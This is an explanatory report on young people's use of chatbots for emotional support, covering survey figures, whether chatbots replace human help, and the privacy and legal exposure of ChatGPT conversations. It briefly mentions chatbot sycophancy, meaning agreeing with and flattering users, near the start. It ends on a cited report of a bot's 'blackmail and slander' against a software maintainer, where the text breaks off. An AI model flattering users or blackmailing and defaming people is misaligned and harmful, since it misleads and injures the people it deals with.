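McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Someone who hears that they were right in a quarrel may well call the answer helpful, even if it was unfair to the other person. The researchers did not see the advice or ask how things turned out.

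Nearly two-thirds of users (63.3%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot for emotional support. Users most often told friends (28.0%), while 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The question was about chatbot use, not the problem itself, so a girl could have talked to her mother about a breakup without mentioning that she had also asked ChatGPT. Some users may have thought that one short chat was not worth mentioning.

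It is also hard to tell whether 63% is high, because the researchers know of no comparable study of how many young people keep ordinary counseling secret from their parents. Users were not generally cut off from professional help. Among young people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall.

Use was more common among girls and young women, 25.0% of whom had used chatbots this way. Among users, Black respondents had about five times the odds of white respondents of doing so at least monthly. The survey had only 16 Black users, however, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to more than 20 times the odds. The difference could matter for the memo, which deliberately included more young people of color.

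### Why do other surveys give such different figures?

Several other organizations have each asked about this once. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of American teenagers conducted shortly before RAND's second survey. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers American children from the age of nine. *AI and Teenagers*, from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, reports on a survey in England and Wales. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) covers students at one English university. Netsafe, an online safety organization, published *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

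| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,032 American AI users aged 9–17 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |
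| The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, published February 2026 | Americans aged 13–24 who reported mental health struggles | Used generative AI for mental health support | 12% |
| Youth Endowment Fund, May–July 2025 | 10,835 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| University of Bath, published November 2026 | 2,020 students at Bath | Used generative AI for mental health support in the past six months | About 25% |
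| Netsafe, published 2026 | 1,202 New Zealanders aged 13–24 | Used AI for advice or emotional support | 30% |

Age explains much of the difference between RAND and Pew. Pew surveyed nobody over 17, and RAND's figure for people under 18 is about 16% rather than 19%. The remaining gap of about four points could be chance, since Pew's margin of error is 3.3 points and RAND's is similar for that age group. The Rithm Project's figure of 18% for personal and relational support among American teens is also fairly close.

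Some of the other differences arise because the percentages describe different groups. Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of children who use AI. They made up 86% of the sample, so the figure equals about 32% of all children surveyed. The Jed Foundation's 12% is a share of only those young people who reported struggling. Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving cite it close to Pew's 12%, so readers could mistake the two figures for measurements of the same thing.

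Even at 32%, Common Sense Media's result is well above RAND's, although its respondents were younger. Its question was broader, since someone can discuss a personal problem without feeling sad or stressed, and its definition of AI included search summaries, image generators and writing assistants as well as chatbots. About 20% of all the children surveyed had used AI for this at least monthly, compared with RAND's 8% for mental health advice. Use rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

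In the same survey, 56% of children said they would talk to a trusted adult first about feelings or personal problems, 32% chose a friend and just 5% an AI chatbot. The share who have ever discussed their feelings with AI is therefore a poor measure of how many prefer it. For questions about health or their body, 12% would try a chatbot first, which fits the memo's account of a girl who found such questions easier to ask a machine. Among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

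A broad definition can produce an even higher figure. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% of American teenagers had used AI "companions" at least once. But only about a third had used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that included role-playing and conversation practice as well as emotional support.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimates depend on the definition used. The researchers used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% met a strict definition, which required a real person to be asking for help with a psychological problem. A loose definition, which counted any mention of mental health, even in passing, raised the share to 4.90%,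 or 23 times as many conversations.

Both numbers are far below the survey results because they count conversations, not people. A student who has 200 conversations about homework and one about loneliness would count as a user in a survey, but only 0.5% of the student's conversations would be about loneliness. The collection is also not a sample of young people, and human reviewers found that about a third of the conversations the model had labeled as mental health were about something else.

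The British figures cover only the past year. Asking teenagers about their whole lives would have raised those figures and widened the gap with Pew's, so the time period does not explain why the British figures are higher.

Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Pew and RAND used panels whose members came from random samples of American households. The British survey, reported in Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), drew on at least nine commercial panels and filled quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. A random sample of the same size, 10,835 respondents, would have a margin of error under one percentage point. But people who sign up for online surveys may be more likely to use chatbots, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias.

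Careless answers are another risk. The researchers removed 4,109 responses, including 2,531 from people who kept choosing the same extreme answer. Any such people they missed could have added false reports of chatbot use and made its link with violence look stronger. Among teenagers who had committed serious violence, 44% had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 38% of victims and 23% of others. The link may well be real, since perpetrators and victims both had much worse mental health than the others.

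OnSide's survey in England, held a few months later, is a reason to treat the 25% with caution. Its figures imply that about 6% of all respondents had asked AI for help with feelings. Including those who asked about friendships or mental health would raise that to at most 16%. OnSide's respondents included younger children, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Who chooses to respond matters even more in student surveys. Bath's 2,020 respondents were 9.1% of the students invited, and those who had used AI this way may have been more likely to answer. The researchers warn that the result may not represent students across the UK. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 40.4% of a sample of first-year applied psychology students in Belgium had used chatbots for mental health purposes. More than half of those users were or had been in psychological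 treatment, so they were not typical of people their age.

Surveys may also undercount teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support. Pew and RAND reached minors through their parents. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that the polling firm did the same for Common Sense Media. A teenager who has told nobody about confiding in ChatGPT might not admit it in a survey that came through a parent, especially if the parent is in the room.

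### Is "increasingly" justified?

Use is growing among Americans aged 12 to 17, in the sense that more of them have tried asking a chatbot for emotional support. The rise in RAND's surveys is too large to be chance alone, and changes in the survey wording and panel would undo this conclusion only if they accounted for nearly all of the rise. Use is also common among Americans aged 18 to 21, but the evidence doesn't show that it is growing. RAND's surveys ended in November 2025, so they don't cover 2026.

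RAND's second paper, which Hopelab and the Center cite, compares its result with the earlier survey. They could have used that comparison to make a better case for a trend.

There is no comparable evidence for Britain or New Zealand. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) says the charity asked detailed questions about mental health for the first time that year, so its finding that chatbots were more commonly used than mental health websites or helplines doesn't show a change over time. Netsafe writes that young people are "increasingly turning to AI" for emotional support, but it ran only one survey. It also draws on professionals who say they see more young people doing this. They may be right, but people who work with troubled teenagers would also notice the practice more once they started asking about it.

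Common Sense Media plans to repeat its March 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, which could give the first trend for those under 12 if the wording stays the same. In March, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, gives a lower figure for the same ages. It is based on the organization's other 2026 survey, which asked about media use in free time. Comparing the two figures would suggest that chatbot use had fallen, but the difference may come from the wording.

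## Do chatbots replace people or add to them?

The phrase "instead of humans" in the memo's title could mean at least three things. Young people might try a chatbot first and talk to people afterwards. They might talk to the chatbot about one subject and to people about everything else. Or they might give up on human support altogether, which would worry most parents far more than the first possibility.

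Researchers often ask whether chatbots are a substitute for support from people or a supplement to it. A chatbot is a substitute when a young person uses it in place of someone they would otherwise have turned to, and a supplement when they use it in addition to support from people. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the young person would have done without a chatbot, which is hard to find out.

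### How the memo's participants used chatbots

The clearest case of trying a chatbot first is the young woman who goes to ChatGPT "before going to people" because her friends take days to reply. Her wording suggests she still goes to people, but if ChatGPT settles the problem first, she may not bother to call anyone about it.

More participants saved a particular subject for the chatbot. After a friend's breakup, one took conflicts with a partner to ChatGPT. Another discussed microaggressions that her white best friend would not understand, and a teenage girl asked about her body. None of them described withdrawing from friends in general.

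Nobody quoted in the memo describes giving up on people completely. The man who preferred ChatGPT to therapy comes closest, but he was comparing it with therapists and may well confide in friends. The young adult estranged from their family had already lost the adults who might have helped, so the chatbot did not replace those adults.

Others turned to a chatbot as well as a person. The boy with the soccer game had already heard his father's advice when he asked a chatbot for more. Some participants used chatbots to prepare for talking to someone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with mental health concerns, includes a similar account of using AI to "work out how to start a difficult conversation".

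In a statement quoted by MindSite News, Emily Weinstein of the Center said that the participants "aren't rejecting human connection" and that many are protecting it, or looking for it where they have not yet found it. Her description fits the participant who stopped talking about conflicts to spare a friend, and probably the man who had nobody to talk to on the night he felt empty. It fits less well for the two young adults who feared that someone would use their secrets against them, because they were mainly protecting themselves.

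Weinstein's reading is also about motives, and considerate motives can still have bad effects. Julia Freeland Fisher, a researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, argues that "burdening one another is building reciprocity". On this view, a friend who never hears about your problems may feel less able to bring you theirs.

### Evidence that chatbots replace people

Fisher advised on a survey by The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection in the age of AI. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* reports that the researchers questioned 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 across the United States and sorted them into four groups. About 28% rarely or never used AI, 39% used it mainly as a practical tool, 18% used it for personal and relational support, and 15% had more intimate exchanges with AI characters.

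The memo's most striking evidence of substitution is this survey's finding that nearly half of teens who use chatbots for emotional support use them more often than they turn to the people in their lives. That figure may include young adults. Hopelab and the Center also describe the 18% as a share of American teens, but it applies to the whole sample, which went up to age 24.

This figure compares how often young people use chatbots with how often they turn to people, but it doesn't show whether they talk to people less than they used to. A student who discusses her worries with a friend once a week might start asking ChatGPT about smaller ones three times a week. She would then use a chatbot more often than she turns to people, though she talks to her friend as much as before. Another student who also asks ChatGPT three times a week, but has cut back from four talks with friends a week to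 one, would give the same answer.

The Rithm Project also found two kinds of people who use AI for emotional support, both of whom say they have many friends. "Social Processors" use AI as one source of help among several, and most say they always have someone to turn to. "Private Processors" use it in place of people because they feel unable to bring their problems to anyone. Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* reports that only 7% of Private Processors always have someone to turn to, and that they are more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

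Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that the number of friends a person has, and even loneliness, barely predicts dependence on AI. Better predictors are feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself, and having no one to turn to. One 24-year-old man had friends who listened, but he went back to AI after a break because he realized "people got tired of me complaining about the same thing".

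The one-time survey can't show whether Private Processors felt this way before they started using AI. People with nobody to confide in might turn to a chatbot, or getting used to a chatbot might lead people to stop seeing friends as people to confide in. The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know?* calls the survey a "snapshot" and treats the lasting effect on relationships as an open question.

The Rithm Project's *It’s there when people aren’t* found that LGBTQ+ respondents were less likely than others to replace people with AI or depend on it, but more likely to hide their use. More of them also avoided AI altogether, which may explain part of the difference. The memo oversampled LGBTQ+ participants, so it could understate how often young people in general replace people with chatbots.

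Surgo Health, a health data company, and The Jed Foundation looked mainly at whether chatbots replace professional care. For the research they published in February 2026, Surgo surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Among those who reported mental health struggles, the 12% who had used generative AI for support faced greater barriers to care. They mentioned cost, a lack of support from parents or other caregivers, and not knowing that help was available. Many also said that AI was easier than talking to people in their lives and let them avoid burdening others. These users may therefore have been using AI in place of friends as well as therapists.

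Short-term relief was common, but neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI was the only support than when people used it before, after or alongside professional care. WCBM's *Youth and AI* reports that one user compared it to "putting a Band-Aid on a gushing wound". A chatbot may well be inadequate on its own, but people who could not get care may also have had more serious problems or less help at home, and either could have made their experience worse regardless of the support they used.

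The comparison also involves few people. Even if all of the roughly 1,300 respondents had reported struggles, 12% would be about 160 users, and the researchers then divided them by whether they had other care. About a third of users said that AI had not prompted them to seek professional care, which concerns The Jed Foundation, though some of them may not have needed that care.

Experiments provide better evidence that talking to a chatbot can change whom people want to talk to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and asked at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

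| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned participants their topics, so the personal conversations probably caused most of the difference. ChatGPT also had no instructions to provide emotional support. But the participants only stated a preference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match what people do.

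*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a separate set of experiments, found that preferences shifted even among participants who had not chosen AI support. The alternative to AI was a stranger, not a friend or relative, and the researchers again did not measure whom people later turned to.

These results suggest how chatbots that supplement human support could come to replace it. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from chatbots often starts by accident, for example when a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. If the reply helps, the worker is more likely to ask again. Rajesh describes students who use AI for essays, then text messages, then breakups, because it "just keeps feeling easier than the alternative".

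Some evidence covers actual contact with people, but it concerns companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less human interaction. Following the same people helps show which came first, but it can't rule out that some were already drifting away from friends for another reason and kept using the chatbot because of that.

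### Evidence that chatbots add to other support

The largest study to ask directly whether chatbots replace other support comes from England. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey that 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, took at school between February and May 2025. In the past year, 662 of them (2.7%) had used platforms such as ChatGPT for mental health support, and 610 of those 662 had also used some other kind of support.

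The researchers sorted these students by the most formal support they had received besides AI. Their published figures imply this breakdown:

| Most formal support besides AI in the past year | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health or social care services | 305 | 46% |
| School, community, friends or family | about 248 | 37% |
| Other online sources only | about 57 | 9% |
| None | 52 | 8% |

The 92% who had other support include students who had used only online sources, such as informational websites. About 84% had received help from friends, family, school, the community or formal services.

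Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it. Their measure can't fully establish this, because it counted students as supplementing if they used even one other source of support at any time in the year. A boy who talked to his mother in September and then confided only in ChatGPT from January would count, as would a girl who saw a nurse about an eating problem but took all her worries about friends to a chatbot. The study does show that few of these students had relied on AI alone for a whole year.

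Of the 649 students who answered, 410 (63.2%) still would have liked additional mental health support, especially those who had self-harmed, often felt lonely or lacked food at home. Of those who rated the AI support, 55.9% found it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. The researchers suggest that AI may be meeting some of the need for support but not all of it. Students could name several kinds of support they wanted, so wanting more did not necessarily mean wanting a therapist.

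The result may not apply to everyone who seeks comfort from a chatbot. The survey listed AI among sources of mental health support that ranged from websites to specialist services, so a student who had asked ChatGPT about a quarrel might not have counted that. Someone with a serious problem probably would have, and would also be more likely to have seen a professional. This framing probably helps explain why the 2.7% is so far below the 25% that the Youth Endowment Fund found in England and Wales soon afterwards. The schools were also mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part did not reach the question about AI.

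Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard found a similar pattern among young adults. In their survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, recent users of AI for mental health were more likely than others to talk to friends and family, but not more likely to seek professional help. This may suggest that chatbots don't usually replace friends, but people who are having a hard time also have more reason to talk to everybody, including a chatbot. They might have talked to friends even more without one.

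RAND's November 2025 survey found more chatbot use among young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Rutgers and Harvard result, because RAND's participants were aged 12 to 21, and parents often arrange appointments for younger teenagers.

The Rithm Project's survey also found that 53% of young people said they set clear boundaries with AI and used it alongside human support, not instead of it. This figure covers young people in general, many of whom use AI mostly for homework. It can therefore be true while nearly half of the much smaller group who seek emotional support from AI turn to it more often than to people.

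A Common Sense Media survey of AI companion users also found that some teenagers replace people with chatbots, while most still spend more time with friends. A third of teenage users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. These findings are compatible because a teenager can see friends every afternoon and still discuss a serious problem, such as a parent's drinking, only with a chatbot.

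### Why these findings can all be true

The surveys measure different things, and one young person could fit nearly all of their findings. For example, an 18-year-old might ask ChatGPT about exam stress most nights and talk to a friend about it at weekends. She might also want to see a therapist, but her parents won't pay for one.

In The Rithm Project's survey, she would be among those who turn to a chatbot more often than to people. In the English study, she would be one of the 92% with other support, because she talks to her friend, and one of the 63% who wanted more. Surgo and The Jed Foundation could count her as using AI in place of professional care. In the Rutgers and Harvard survey, she would be a recent user who talks to friends but has not sought professional help.

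A single percentage can also hide differences between users. A Social Processor and a Private Processor might send ChatGPT the same number of messages, even though only one of them has somebody else to ask. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) notes that research has mostly examined the exchange between user and chatbot, with less attention to how that support fits into the user's existing relationships.

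None of these surveys shows what the 18-year-old would have done without ChatGPT. The chatbot replaced a conversation with a person if she would otherwise have called her friend, but not if she would have lain awake worrying. Researchers could ask her, but she would have to guess, like the 15-year-old in Figueroa's interviews who thought he would probably have asked his mother. Comparing her with someone who doesn't use chatbots would not settle it either, because the two may differ in how upset they are, how much they like to talk and whether their friends are awake.

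### What happens when a chatbot disappears?

The withdrawal of an app called Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026 offers a partial answer. Slingshot AI had built Ash for adults with everyday emotional difficulties and withdrew it because the British rules for such products were unclear. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, then asked former users where they had turned for support. Of the 384 who named their main source since the withdrawal, the largest groups were these:

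| Main source of support after Ash | Share |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 27.1% |
| No support sought | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counselor | 8.1% |
| Other mental health or well-being apps | 5.5% |
| National Health Service | 4.9% |

Most of these people did not turn to other people for support after losing the app. But they could still use ChatGPT, so they had lost only one chatbot. Among the 280 who did not make general-purpose AI their main source of support, 36% had sought no support and 23% relied mainly on friends, family or a partner. If teenagers followed the same pattern, taking away their chatbots would leave more of them without support than would turn to friends, family or a partner.

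There are good reasons not to assume that it would. All the respondents were adults, and only 44 were under 25. Just 5.3% of the people invited took part, and they had used Ash more than the rest. Some respondents who sought no support may not have needed any. The researchers also did not measure how much respondents talked to friends before Ash was withdrawn, so those who relied on friends afterwards may have done so all along. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that people suffer when its product is unavailable.

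Stamatis and colleagues suggest following British users over time and comparing them with users in countries where the app stayed available. If British users started talking to friends more after January and the others did not, the app's withdrawal would be a likely cause.

### A study that could settle the question

A randomized experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers would recruit young people who already use chatbots for emotional support and ask a random half to stop for a month while the rest continued. Each evening, everyone would report whether anything had upset them, whether they had used a chatbot and whether they had talked to a person about it. Random assignment would make the two groups similar at the start, so those who continued would show roughly what the others would have done if they had kept using chatbots.

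Suppose those who kept using chatbots used one for 50 out of every 100 upsetting events and talked to a person about 40, while those who stopped talked to a person about 55. Access to chatbots would then have prevented 15 conversations with people for every 50 chatbot uses, so about three in ten uses would have replaced a conversation with a person. In the other seven, the young person would have talked to someone anyway or told nobody. If those who stopped talked to a person about only 30 events, chatbots would have led young people to talk to others more, perhaps by helping them work out what to say.

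To separate the three meanings of "instead of people", the researchers would also need to ask what the problem was and whom the person told first. A participant might tell friends about exams within minutes but never mention a fear about their body, and a total across all topics would hide that difference.

Existing experiments are related, but they don't test what happens when a teenager who confides in ChatGPT loses access to it. Everyone in the 28-day study used ChatGPT, so it had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI, and studied the effects on their relationships. But the people assigned to Replika may never have wanted a companion chatbot.

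Asking young people to stop using chatbots for emotional support would also be difficult. Researchers could not responsibly ask this of someone in crisis, and some participants would use a chatbot anyway. A month might be long enough to see whom they call after a bad day but too short to see whether a neglected friendship recovers. Recruiting teenagers would be even harder, because researchers normally need a parent's permission to study someone under 18, and most of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for this kind of help.

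## Are the conversations as private as the young people believe?

Two young adults in the memo confided in chatbots because they thought nobody could use their secrets against them. One also called a ChatGPT conversation "just exclusive to you" and easy to delete. Deleting a chat usually erases it within a month. But OpenAI's staff can read a chat in some circumstances, and lawyers and police have used chats against the people who wrote them.

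OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set separate privacy rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a user who switches can't assume that the same settings apply. OpenAI's rules matter most here because ChatGPT is the only chatbot that quoted participants named.

### What happens to one message

If a 19-year-old with a free ChatGPT account writes that she wants to leave her boyfriend, OpenAI stores the message on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat stays in her account until she deletes it, whether or not she archives it.

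If a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Deleting the chat also doesn't remove any copy that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

ChatGPT's memory feature is easier to overlook. It can save facts about a user as "memories", and OpenAI says the feature may also add relevant details from past chats to new ones if the user leaves that setting on. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The 19-year-old could delete the conversation, ask for weekend plans a month later, and get an answer that takes the breakup into account.

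| What the user does | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|
| Archives a chat | The whole chat, until the user deletes it |
| Deletes a chat | The chat for up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons; any separately saved memories and files |
| Uses a temporary chat | A copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Deletes a saved memory | A log of it for up to 30 days; the original chat, unless the user deletes that too |

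OpenAI may also use her message and ChatGPT's reply to improve its models, unless she has turned this off in the settings or is using a temporary chat. Deleting a chat later would not undo any training already done on it.

A person might read the message too. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and contractors to look at chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users with problems, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs their access and asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". Employees and contractors probably never read most chats, because there are so many.

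Her message could also affect the ads she sees. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that ChatGPT chooses the ads on its Free and Go plans using the current question, the user's rough location and device type. If she agrees to personalized ads, past chats and memories can also influence the choice, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI's public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*.

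OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers. It also does not allow ads near sensitive topics such as mental health, and its advertising policy appears to define these topics broadly, listing grief, loneliness and relationship distress. The 19-year-old should therefore see no ads beside her chat about the breakup. But a rule about where ads appear does not by itself stop that chat from influencing which ad she sees beside a later question about vacations.

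The Blaze reported that OpenAI would not show ads to users who are under 18 or who it believes are under 18. OpenAI told users in an email, reprinted by Botcrawl, that it predicts their ages to give teenagers a safer experience. A 16-year-old who entered a false birth date would depend on that prediction for these protections. Most of the people quoted in the memo are 18 or older, so the protections would not apply to them.

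### Parents, other people with the phone, and intruders

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) recounts that OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed plans for self-harm with ChatGPT. At launch, parents who linked their account to a teenager's could not read the chats, but OpenAI would alert them if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. A girl could expect these controls not to reveal her questions about her body to her parents, but an alert could tell parents that their teenager was suicidal, which might save the teenager's life.

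A brother who picks up his sister's unlocked phone can open the app and read every chat she has not deleted. Deleting a chat works well against him because it leaves her account immediately. But if he asks his own questions from her account, a saved memory could still reveal something about her.

Someone who steals her password could read the same chats from anywhere, and an intruder in OpenAI's own systems might reach many users' chats at once. Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving warn that chatbot companies are vulnerable to data breaches, but they describe no breach that exposed what young people had confided. Any company that stores such material faces this risk, and users who delete old chats are less exposed to it.

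### Police and courts

The court case closest to the memo's accounts involves a boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. In 2023 he sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, arguing that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. Defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them into the public record, where strangers can now read them. In one, at 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. One of his lawyers said the chats did not affect how the case ended.

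Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The number of investigations and lawsuits involving chats must be higher, because police and lawyers do not have to present everything they collect. OpenAI also disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still very few for such a widely used service.

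Police often don't need the company's help to read someone's chats. A defense lawyers' representative told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when officers ask to look through their phone. One Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

Deleting material is also riskier once a lawsuit has begun. A tire salesman in Michigan asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still recover an email he had deleted. His former employer, which was suing him, used the question to argue that he had tampered with evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

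OpenAI sometimes contacts the authorities on its own initiative. Its software scans chats for signs of danger, and human reviewers report a user to the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2026 the company told the FBI about a Florida man whose chats repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats.

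In another case, critics say OpenAI disclosed too little. It banned the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep her chats secret. The judge ordered their release on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives.

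The shooter had described herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, and the judge treated its replies to her as a central issue. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits the disclosure of electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. The case is exceptional, and another court could decide differently. For now, users can't count on that law to keep their chats out of court.

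### The months when deleted chats were not erased

*Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes how Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025, to preserve ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the chats might contain evidence. OpenAI therefore kept even deleted and temporary chats, which it would normally have erased within 30 days. VentureBeat quoted users who were shocked to learn this, including one whose post drew more than a million views.

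The order covered free and paid personal accounts. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, whose administrators decide how long to keep chats. OpenAI fought the order, and its obligation to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could access it.

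One participant said that "you can just delete a ChatGPT log." That interview took place in spring 2026, when the normal deletion rule applied again, but the belief would have been wrong for more than four months of 2025. If an American deleted a chat in July 2025, for example, it disappeared from the screen but OpenAI kept a copy.

The lawsuit also forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million other conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the demand in January. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Judge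 Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

These disclosures pose much less of a threat to any one user than R.K.C.'s case did. OpenAI anonymized the 20 million chats, and the news organizations wanted evidence about their articles, not users' personal lives. But even without names, a detailed family story can identify its author to someone who knows the family. Chats that users had deleted well before May 2025 should not be in the sample, because OpenAI would already have erased them.

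### Would a therapist or school counselor keep the secret?

A patient can usually stop a court from hearing what they told a therapist, but this protection, called privilege, does not cover chatbot conversations. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use a financial executive's conversations with Claude about his defense against fraud charges. He had claimed attorney-client privilege, but Claude is not a lawyer, and his lawyers had not asked him to consult it.

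That ruling was about legal advice, not emotional support. But Laura Abelson, a law professor who specializes in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to treat chatbot conversations as privileged unless a law says they are. Lawyers now warn clients that prosecutors or opponents could demand their chats with Claude or ChatGPT, according to a Reuters report excerpted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants chats to be protected much as conversations with a doctor or lawyer are. This would help users, and OpenAI would also have to hand over fewer chats.

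Therapists can't promise complete secrecy either. They generally have to report child abuse, and many states require or allow them to warn someone a patient threatens. Parents can often see a minor's records. When people sue over harm to their mental health, as R.K.C. did, the other side can often demand their therapy records too. Under their professional rules, school counselors are supposed to keep what students tell them private unless someone is at risk of serious harm, but only some states let them refuse to testify about it.

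Still, a therapist normally explains these limits before the patient reveals anything. A ChatGPT user has to look for them in OpenAI's help pages, and someone who feels empty at night is unlikely to do that before starting to chat.

### Whom do young people want to keep secrets from?

Confiding in a chatbot does not start gossip at school. A contractor in another city who read a girl's question about her body could not embarrass her in front of her classmates. OnSide's survey suggests that gossip by friends is common, while the 12 known court cases in two years are very few, even if the true total is many times higher.

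A young person who trusts ChatGPT with everyday secrets more than a talkative friend may be judging the risk correctly. But assuming that chats are safe is much riskier for someone who might face a lawsuit or a police investigation. A court record can stay public for decades, long after gossip has usually faded, and chats often reveal more than a search history because they include the writer's reasons and feelings.

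### The bot that shamed a software developer

Hopelab and the Center cite a February 2026 report in The Register, a technology news site, to show that confiding in chatbots carries hidden risks. They write that a chatbot's unpredictable behavior led to "blackmail and slander" in one case. The victim was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the programming language Python.

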